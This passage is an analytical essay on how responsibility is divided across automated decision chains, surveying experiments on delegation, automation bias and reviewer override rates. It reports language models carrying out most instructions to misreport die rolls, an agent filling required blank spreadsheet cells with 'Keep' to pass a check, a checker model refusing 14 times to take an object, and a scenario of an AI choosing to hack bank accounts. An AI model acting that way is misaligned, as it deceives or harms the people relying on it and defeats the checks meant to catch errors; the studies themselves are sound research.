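The way people specify a task also affects how honestly they behave. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw ten rolls privately and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes got 60. The first study assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

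| Condition | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each number from one to six | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

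A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the three machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write something like "if I roll a two, report a six". With the dial, she could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie to get it. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating feel less dishonest. Participants probably weren't confused about the result, at least with the example data, because a separate group could generally predict what a machine trained on each set would do.

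The dial may exaggerate the difference. Presumably only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories. The sums of money were tiny, and a manager who sets a goal for lending software faces laws and colleagues that these participants did not. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that vague instructions make wrongdoing easier than they are of how much wrongdoing such instructions would cause in a bank.

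Someone who gives software a broad goal leaves part of the specification to it. A landlord who tells software to maximise income, rather than to raise every rent by 10 per cent, lets it choose the means. In one real case, the US Department of Justice sued the maker of rent-setting software, advertised as driving "every possible opportunity to increase price", over an alleged price-fixing scheme. Someone who sets such a goal should answer for the means she could have expected, even if she never named them.

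In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, much as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, they found a small difference. On average, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85 per cent.

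The agents differed much more. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned money for following instructions. Over the two tasks, these human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such instructions and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. In the tax task, the models complied about 60 per cent of the time.

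When the researchers added warnings, a general reminder about fairness worked less well than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own instructions. But someone has to think of a particular wrong before banning it, whereas a human agent may refuse an instruction that nobody thought to prohibit. When software takes over the later stages and complies more readily, the person who writes the instructions loses a check on her own mistakes and bad intentions. This is probably the best evidence that how a task is specified matters more when the rest of the chain is automated.

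### Giving each setting an owner

The obvious objection is that if responsibility is spread over a whole system, nobody is responsible. The family of a man killed in a strike can confront the officer who approved it. If the army instead tells them that control was "distributed" among 200 people, they may reasonably conclude that no one will answer for his death.

Two people who push a car off a cliff together are each fully responsible for it. Responsibility need not shrink when it is shared, even among 200 people, so the objection is not decisive. In practice, though, everyone in a long chain can assume that somebody else has checked, and organisations can use this to avoid blame. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used software to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors approved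 the denials, but somebody else must have decided that they could do it in batches.

An organisation can avoid some of this by naming one person for each important setting.

| Setting | What its owner must do | What she must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data currency | Set a maximum age for each kind of data, and hold back cases that exceed it | When did anyone last confirm that this building was a barracks? |
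| Threshold | Choose the cut-off, and estimate the errors on both sides of it | How many good borrowers do we refuse to avoid one default? |
| Pace | Limit the number of cases per reviewer | How long did the officer have for this file? |
| Authority to stop | Halt the chain when errors exceed an agreed level, without asking permission | Who knew about the errors, and when did she act? |

These duties are much more specific than a duty to use AI responsibly, and an investigator could check afterwards whether the owner performed them. Keeping data current is a good example, since Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* considers outdated intelligence a more likely cause of the strike on the school in Minab than an AI failure.

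Naming an owner helps only if she controls the setting. If the owner of data currency has no budget for new satellite images and no power to hold back a strike, the army has only moved the moral crumple zone to an earlier stage. In that case, she should be able to refuse the job or record her objection, so that responsibility passes to the person who denied her the means. The search up the chain can stop at whoever understood the problem, or should have, and had the power to fix it.

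The view faces a harder problem when settings interact. Suppose the person who sets the threshold lets the software list any building that is at least 70 per cent likely to be military, because she expects an officer to spend half an hour checking each one. The person who sets the pace then cuts the time to four minutes, because he believes the software lists only near-certain targets. Each choice is sensible given what that person believes about the other, but together they remove the check that would have protected people in listed buildings that are not military.

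So somebody also has to approve the settings together, and again whenever one changes. She is the person the tracing condition requires. She can't verify everything herself, just as a pilot can't inspect every part of an aircraft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check what he can before he depends on it, and that designers must make such checks possible. If a vendor won't let a lender test its software, the lender has a good reason not to buy it. If the lender buys it anyway, it can't later excuse a wrongful refusal by saying it didn't know how the software worked.

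## How to measure what each stage changes

People who hold the four views disagree on three points. The first is what counts as influence. Those who stress the final act count the step that directly causes a death or the loss of a job, while those who stress search count the applicants whose files nobody opened. The second is whether reviewers correct earlier errors. If they usually do, a poor recommendation causes little harm, but if they rarely do, the approver adds little beyond formal approval. The third is whether blame should follow influence. A software vendor may have had more effect than the employer on who got an interview and still be less to blame.

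Researchers can settle much of the dispute about reviewers by counting how often people overrule software and how often they are right to do so. Whether blame should follow influence is a moral question. But people will make little progress on either question while they mean different things by "influence", because each side can look at the same bank or army and find that the stage it favours has the most influence.

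### The substitution test

The substitution test gives influence a definite meaning. For a stage *s*, it is the probability that a case ends differently when AI does *s* rather than a person, with all else fixed:

*I*(*s*) = P(outcome with AI at *s* ≠ outcome with a person at *s*)

A bank could estimate this for recommendations by having both its software and its loan officers make a recommendation on each of 1,000 old loan applications. The same managers would then approve or refuse each application twice, once for each recommendation, without knowing where the recommendation came from. If the two decisions differed for 80 applications, the result would be 8 per cent.

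Those 80 might include 40 errors that the software avoided and 40 new ones that it made. The bank's error rate would then stay the same even though 80 people got different answers. The bank should therefore also count the changes in each direction. Loan officers differ from one another too, so if swapping one for another changes 60 answers in 1,000, the software's 80 is unremarkable.

Liu and Liu (2026) included a baseline of this kind in their test of AI financial analysts, *Reading Is Not Using*. They inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a settlement payment, into the filings of twelve US companies and measured how likely a language model was to choose "sell". They then replaced it with five neutral paragraphs of the same length, one at a time, to measure how much the answer changed without a relevant warning. In a filing of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the warning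 raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. In filings of 32,000 tokens or more, it had no more effect than neutral text. Yet even at 128,000 tokens, the model could state the facts in the warning for all twelve companies when asked.

Someone auditing a chain from its logs may be able to see that a recruiter or a program opened an applicant's references, but not whether the references affected the decision.

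"All else fixed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone at the later stages makes the same decisions as before, or that they keep the same habits but respond to whatever reaches them. The second reading is the useful one, because under the first the manager's answer is fixed and no recommendation could matter. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of a decision's effect can come through such responses. In its simulation, a clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis over many steps, and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of working. About 46 per cent of that effect came from what the clinician and the AI would have done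 afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition.

The test measures what handing a stage to AI changes, which may be little even when the stage is important. If a manager and a program would both raise a lender's cut-off from 600 to 620, specification gets a score of zero, although the higher cut-off turns away 400 people. Someone who stresses specification can fairly object if that score is taken to mean the stage doesn't matter.

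### Two filters in a row

The results for different stages don't have to add up to 100 per cent, though they would be easier to interpret if they did. For example, an employer's software might check qualifications at one filter and work history at the next, and a candidate must pass both to get an interview.

In one case, both AI filters pass a man whom a person at either filter would have rejected. Replacing either filter with a person changes the outcome, so each stage has an effect of 1 and the effects add up to 2. In another case, both AI filters reject a woman whom people at both filters would have passed. Replacing only one filter changes nothing because the other still rejects her. The effects add up to zero, although she would have got the interview if people had done both stages.

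Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the same two structures with a forest fire. If the wood is so wet that only lightning and an arsonist's match together can start a fire, removing either one prevents it. If either is enough on its own, removing one makes no difference, so by a simple test of removing one at a time, neither caused the fire.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure that handles both structures. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so *k* is 5 and each supporter's degree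 is 1/6.

For the man whom both filters wrongly passed, *k* is 0 and each filter has degree 1. For the woman whom both wrongly rejected, one filter's decision would have to change before the other's could affect the outcome, so each has degree 1/2. These numbers needn't add up to 1 either, but each filter still has some responsibility even though the other made the same mistake.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a group's joint result, does give shares that add up. The calculation starts with people at both filters, hands the filters to AI one at a time, and credits each filter with the change that occurs at its turn. It is then repeated in the opposite order, and the two results are averaged. For the man, the first handover changes nothing, because the remaining person still rejects him, and the second gets him through. The woman loses the interview at the first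 handover, and the second changes nothing. Each filter goes first in one order and second in the other, so its share is 1/2 in both cases.

| | Both AI filters pass him; people would reject him | Both AI filters reject her; people would pass her |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with a person at one filter | Rejected | Rejected |
| Outcome with people at both | Rejected | Passed |
| Substitution test, each filter | 1 | 0 |
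| Degree of responsibility, each filter | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share, each filter | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern require that the shares add up to the group's total, that nobody's share depend on their name, and that a person's share not fall if her contribution to the blame of every possible subgroup stays the same or rises. Only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. They also mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour nobody can divide among the ingredients, and who would presumably reject the first requirement.

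The right measure depends on its purpose. An employer considering whether to put a recruiter back at one filter needs the substitution test, because it describes the employer's actual chain. A court dividing compensation between two vendors needs shares that add up to the total. Neither should treat a share of 1/2 as half the guilt.

The result of the substitution test also depends on who does the other stages. If the employer had run it before buying any software, with people at both filters, the results would have been the reverse. If an AI at one filter wrongly passes the man, the person at the other still rejects him, but if it wrongly rejects the woman, she loses the interview. An employer that automates the first filter and sees no unqualified people getting through could be badly wrong to assume that automating the second will be just as safe.

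### What a reviewer corrects and what she spoils

The dispute about reviewers bears directly on how much influence the earlier stages have. Suppose an AI's recommendations are wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A reviewer overrules wrong recommendations at rate *r* and right ones at rate *q*, and each case has only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong one corrects it. The final error rate is

0.1(1 − *r*) + 0.9*q*

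The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers those she introduces. In 1,000 cases with *q* at 0.02, she spoils 18 of the 900 right recommendations. If *r* is 0.2, she corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones and misses 80, which leaves 98 cases wrong (9.8 per cent), only two fewer than before her review. If *r* is 0.8, she misses only 20 and the error rate falls to 3.8 per cent. Review helps only if she corrects more cases than she spoils, which here requires *r* to be above 0.18.

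Reducing errors through review gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who corrects all of them but also overrules 2 per cent of the right ones nearly doubles the error rate, to 1.98 per cent. An organisation might therefore decide to drop the review.

But that assumes all errors are equally bad. If wrongly approving a strike is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, an officer with the first example's figures does more good than harm as long as *r* is above 0.009.

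The formula also gives how much of an earlier improvement reaches the people affected. Suppose a person takes over the recommendations and gets 6 per cent wrong instead of 10. The final error rate falls from 9.8 to about 6.7 per cent with the weaker reviewer, but only from 3.8 to about 3.1 per cent with the stronger one. In general, a fraction 1 − *r* − *q* of any change in the recommendations' error rate carries through to the final error rate, so how much the recommendation stage matters depends on who reviews it.

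Real reviewers don't have fixed rates. They get tired, and they catch obvious mistakes more often than plausible ones. The formula also covers only the cases that reach reviewers, so it leaves out qualified applicants whom a filter has dropped.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human contribution by how much uncertainty about the outcome remains for an observer who already knows everything the machine did. The contribution is 0 if the observer can predict every outcome and 1 if knowing what the machine did doesn't help at all. In their model of a weapon whose operator has the final say, the operator's contribution drops below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that merely demanding a human in the loop can be misleading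 and futile.

That conclusion seems right, but a high share doesn't mean good control. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every case would score 1, because nobody could predict her answers from the software's. A careful reviewer whose software never made a mistake might score close to 0, even if she would have caught any mistake. The review formula avoids this problem by separating good overrides from bad ones, but using it requires finding out which recommendations were wrong.

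### More cases, more errors

All these measures assume a fixed number of cases, but automation often increases it. If 5 per cent of an army's strikes hit the wrong building, 50 strikes will hit 2.5 wrong buildings on average, and 500 will hit 25. A test on a sample of files would find no difference, because the error rate hasn't changed. Even if new software cut the rate to 2 per cent, 500 strikes would hit 10 wrong buildings on average, four times as many as the original 50 strikes did. To keep the average at 2.5, the rate would have to fall to 0.5 per cent.

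For a family in one of those buildings, the relevant comparison is with what would have happened without the software, which may be nothing. The substitution test can capture this if it starts from every building in the town rather than from the files on an officer's desk.

Making more decisions can do good as well as harm. A lender that answers 500 applications instead of 50 at the same 5% error rate makes 22.5 more mistakes, but it also gives 427.5 more correct answers, some to people who would otherwise have gone without a loan.

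### Moving one decision at a time

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a real substitution test on software agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, they gave single decisions, such as where to look next or whether a result is good enough, to Jev, a specialised model that picks from a fixed set of answers. The main model, called the host, did the rest. They tested six hosts on answering questions from documents, editing spreadsheets, and finding and using objects in a household described in text.

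Checking a finished spreadsheet is the decision most like a review. Adding a check by Jev raised the success rate of a weak host, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60.0 to 66.4 per cent, but lowered that of a much stronger one, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 87.9 to 81.1 per cent. In one of Sol's tasks, some cells were supposed to stay blank. Jev rejected the spreadsheet, automatic feedback pointed out the empty cells, and Sol filled them with the word "Keep".

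The review formula probably explains this. Mini failed 40 per cent of the tasks without a check, so a checker would help if its rate of correcting bad work were more than 1.5 times its rate of spoiling good work. Sol failed only 12 per cent, so that ratio would have to be more than about seven. The comparison is approximate, because an agent whose work Jev rejects has to try again and may fail again.

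These figures combine two changes, since Wu and colleagues both added a check and gave it to Jev. They also had each host do the check itself, with the same evidence and opportunity to revise. That alone raised mini to 64.6 per cent and lowered Sol to 83.9, so more than half of each effect came from adding a check. Giving the check to Jev instead raised mini by another 1.8 points and lowered Sol by another 2.9. Only this last comparison is a substitution test, and the differences are 5 and 8 tasks out of 280, which could be chance.

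The household tasks are better evidence that the effects of single decisions aren't additive. When mini had a record of everything it had done so far, it completed 107 of 134 tasks by itself.

| Decisions given to Jev | Tasks completed by GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| What to do with an object once the agent is holding it | 104 |
| Where to search | 120 |
| Where to search, and what to do with a held object | 130 |
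| Where to search, and whether to pick an object up | 110 |

If the separate effects of searching and handling simply added up, the agent would have completed 117 tasks, but it completed 130. Letting Jev decide whether to pick things up instead cancelled most of the benefit of the better search. In one task, the agent reached the right desk, but Jev declined 14 times to take the alarm clock, until the steps ran out.

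Under the Shapley method, search accounts for 19.5 of the 23 additional tasks, the average of its contributions when it comes first (13) and second (26). Handling accounts for 3.5, the average of −3 and 10. That average doesn't show that Jev's handling was slightly harmful alone but valuable alongside a better search.

Even the claim that it was harmful alone depends on the baseline. Mini completed 96 tasks when it was given only its last two steps, and 104 is an improvement on that. Jev also received the full history and some of the task's instructions, so part of its advantage may have come from better information rather than better judgment.

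All of this replaces one AI with another, so a bank can't learn from it what would happen if a loan officer took over from its software. It is still evidence against a single fixed ranking of the stages, since the same handover helped one host and hurt another.

### From influence to blame

An auditor who knew exactly how much each stage changed the outcome still wouldn't know whom to blame. People don't generally assign blame by influence alone. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money. When the user had told the AI to hack them, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4, though they thought the loss depended about equally on each. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they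 rated the AI's blame at 73.7 and the user's at 49.7. These opinions about an obvious crime don't establish who deserves blame, but there are good reasons to consider more than influence when assigning it.

Blame depends partly on foresight. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of *blame* of 1/10, the responsibility he could expect to have given what he knew. Sometimes what a person should have known is the more appropriate test, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

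Blame also depends on what else someone could have done, and at what cost. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start with how much a different action would have reduced the chance of harm, then multiply this by (*N* − *c*)/*N*. Here *c* is the additional cost of that action to the person, and *N* sets how heavily to count cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame him for not doing so, even though his choice determined whether Tom lived.

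Suppose an analyst and an officer could each have cut the chance of a wrongful strike by 50 percentage points, the analyst just by making a phone call and the officer by defying her commander. If *N* is 10 and the costs of acting are 1 for the analyst and 8 for the officer, the analyst's blameworthiness is 0.45 and the officer's is 0.1. Nobody can measure such costs precisely, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to them is somewhat subjective. But an army that punishes refusals gives its officers a better excuse, and presumably takes on more of the blame itself.

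Sometimes nobody could have changed the outcome alone. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish and does the same, so each can truthfully claim that he made almost no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern would still blame the group, to the extent that its members could have coordinated without great difficulty. Two vendors whose filters both wrongly reject the same woman have a similar excuse. The employer that bought both has a much weaker excuse, since it could have tested them together.

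Duty also matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a checker shouldn't be held responsible for an error merely because it could have caught it, if nobody had assigned it that check. Otherwise, a clerk who posts a bank's letters might be responsible for every refusal she could have questioned.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds duty into a system for investigating accidents among AI agents and robots. An investigator learns which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. Separating breaches of duty from effects on the outcome is useful because either can occur without the other.

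Du and Chen give an example of the second. A malicious agent follows the rule "if the other agent sends its message, do harm; otherwise behave". The other agent's innocent message is then a cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1, because the harm would not have happened without it. Their system therefore finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and made a difference to the outcome. This rule seems sensible for deciding who pays compensation, but it may be too lenient for discipline, because an officer who approves strikes without opening the files has neglected her duty even if every target turns out to be military.

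## How often people correct the AI's advice

A reviewer gives an organisation control over AI-assisted decisions only if she overrules the AI when it is wrong and mostly accepts its advice when it is right. The rates *r* and *q* in the review formula represent these two behaviours, and giving her the "final say" doesn't determine either rate. Psychologists and engineers began studying this problem long before banks used machine learning, at first with pilots and plant operators in mind.

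*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that covers both following wrong advice (a *commission error*) and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an *omission error*). A loan officer makes a commission error if she refuses a good borrower on the software's recommendation, and an omission error if she overlooks a forged payslip because no warning appeared. People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*.

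### When the machine stops working

Early experiments mostly tested how well people take over when automation fails. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave thirty people a fast-changing control task and varied whether people or the machine monitored the displays, came up with options, chose one and carried it out. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but when it failed, those who hadn't been doing that part themselves recovered worse. Letting the machine choose the option barely improved performance, though it gave people less work and a better grasp of the situation.

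A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments found that the more a system automated, the better people performed when it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, counting both later stages and higher levels as more automation. It then correlated those ranks with performance. The average correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown.

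The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, roughly the step from ranking to recommendation. In medicine, this is the difference between software that interprets a patient's symptoms and software that names a treatment. For the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The suggested explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to keep track of the facts and are therefore better prepared to take over.

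If this is right, people lose the most control at the recommendation stage. But the −0.90 correlation seems to come from only two experiments, since the other four apparently didn't measure recovery in the same way. A rank correlation also measures only how consistently people did worse, not how much worse they did.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether any would come too close. For the other half, the software itself moved one of the aircraft. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix a missed conflict, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many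 they fixed.

Twelve seconds could matter a great deal to two aircraft but hardly at all to a loan applicant. The experiment also can't separate the effect of delegating recommendation from that of delegating execution, because the more automated version chose the action and carried it out.

Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of the lumberjack effect, found no such trade-off among licensed crews in a nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve failed in the simulator while the software assisting the crew kept working, so it is no surprise that more assistance did no harm. They also acknowledge that few of the 18 experiments used real operators, and they consider the question open for real workplaces, which seems fair given the evidence on both sides.

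### Hiring advice that favours one race

When hiring software fails, it usually still produces plausible recommendations, so the reviewer has to notice which ones are wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led from the University of Washington, had 528 people in the United States choose applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. Wilson and colleagues had matched these four on quality. The fifth applicant was plainly unsuitable. Participants first chose without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased AI recommendations in random order. The severely biased AI recommended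 both applicants of one race and neither of the other.

The results for the better-paid jobs were as follows.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely in favour | 100% | 90% |
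| Severely against | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them.

But these figures don't show that participants ignored evidence that the AI was wrong. Any three of the four qualified applicants would have been a defensible choice, so participants may have used the AI to break a tie. They also had to pick three people, so anyone who accepted both of a severely biased AI's recommendations and added one of the other two applicants counted as favouring the AI's preferred race.

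The experiment is therefore better evidence of how bias spreads than of how often reviewers miss an error they could have seen. The spread of bias is still serious for applicants, because in real hiring many of them are probably almost equally qualified, and a recruiter can't detect a racial preference by checking whether one recommended applicant is qualified.

Some participants weren't reading closely. They chose the unsuitable applicant in 345 of 2,300 trials, though the AI never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues left those trials out of the analysis, but such decisions would still count when an employer was hiring.

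### Professionals who mostly went their own way

People who make such decisions for a living relied on AI much less in an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

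The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks for money. In one, which stood in for work, they added up numbers. In the other, which stood in for a loan, they received a sum that grew and decided how much of it to pay back. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. The human resources staff earned more if the person they chose had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if that person had repaid more. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

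Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

But the professionals' independence didn't prevent discrimination. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also biased their choices against Italians. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

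These professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but they rejected fair and discriminatory advice about equally, so a high override rate is poor evidence of control. Errors are also harder to define here than they seem. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately on the researchers' data, so a professional who overruled it to be fair could expect to lose money. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

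*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) found that people can make poor use of good advice. Online workers read eight short biographies and picked the four that belonged to, say, surgeons rather than physicians. Averaged over six occupations, people working alone found 58 per cent of the right candidates and a neural network found 85 per cent, but people who saw the network's picks found only 66 per cent. A simpler model found 83 per cent on its own, and people who saw its picks found 72 per cent, more than those who saw the network's. Random advice did not significantly reduce people's accuracy.

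Wilson's participants had nothing to lose by following the AI, whereas Peng's could read biographies that often showed the right answer. This may be why Peng's participants could disregard random picks, but it doesn't explain why they also disregarded so many good ones.

### Errors with a known answer

Medical experiments come closer to measuring *r* directly, because the researchers know the right answer in each case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

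| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall error rate if the AI is wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the review formula to the other two. Only the very experienced radiologists would have made fewer errors than the AI alone, and only slightly fewer. Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected, but hardly changed how often they departed from right ones. Real products presumably make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, which would make it even harder for a reviewer with these rates to improve on them.

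In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' much higher one, because the 560 assessments include every case in which the AI was right or agreed with the pathologists. The advice also led them to correct 29 of their own mistakes, so by this measure it did slightly more harm than good.

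How much people rely on AI advice also varies widely in security tasks. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave some of them advice from an AI and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias (relying too much on the AI), which levelled off among people who knew more.

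*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These results are encouraging about future officers, but the experiment covered only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. It didn't test whether the cadets would notice a threat or a family that the software had missed.

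Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it had shown and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially.

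The mark was gone by then, so participants had only a shaky memory to weigh against the robot's confident advice. Changing their minds was reasonable if they believed the robot had seen more than they had. Even a conscientious officer is in much the same position if she has only the software's summary of a target.

### What helps reviewers correct errors

A common proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that this reduces over-reliance. It is probably worth doing where the reviewer has a file to read. But Holbrook's participants and the pathologists also gave their own answers first, and the advice still misled many of them. Deciding first records what the reviewer thought, but she also needs something to consult when the AI disagrees.

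People may be more likely to correct an AI's advice when they have independent evidence to check it against. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect used a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could read the allegations and look up the family's records, which gave them other reasons to doubt a score that looked odd.

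Explanations are a weaker substitute. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task unaided. For example, a reviewer can quickly verify a note that an applicant lacks a nursing licence, but not a list of forty weighted factors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who managed uncrewed vehicles used automated advice more accurately when the system was transparent, but not when it displayed its confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to the screen, including visual explanations and comparisons of past performance, and found that none significantly improved how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), however, reports that explaining an AI's bias led non-experts to make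 fairer decisions in a simulated parole task.

The evidence on time and workload is mixed. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their estimates were further off. In air traffic control, students were 1.75 times less likely to fix a missed conflict for each point their reported workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. They also missed more when they were more tired than usual. A lower caseload seems likely to help, but none of these experiments establishes how many loan files or targets a person can review properly in a day.

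Feedback is harder still to provide. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override it. Employers will find it difficult to give such feedback, since they rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. Without feedback, practice may increase over-reliance. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people relied too heavily on an AI that proposed complete decisions, and did so more as they used it, even when they used it only briefly at a time. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest training reviewers with cases where the AI is known to be wrong, which would at least let them practise disagreeing with it.

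Telling people that a decision is important may not make them better at correcting an AI's wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment with 52 people, those facing higher stakes relied more on wrong advice than the others. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if worried people look for reassurance.

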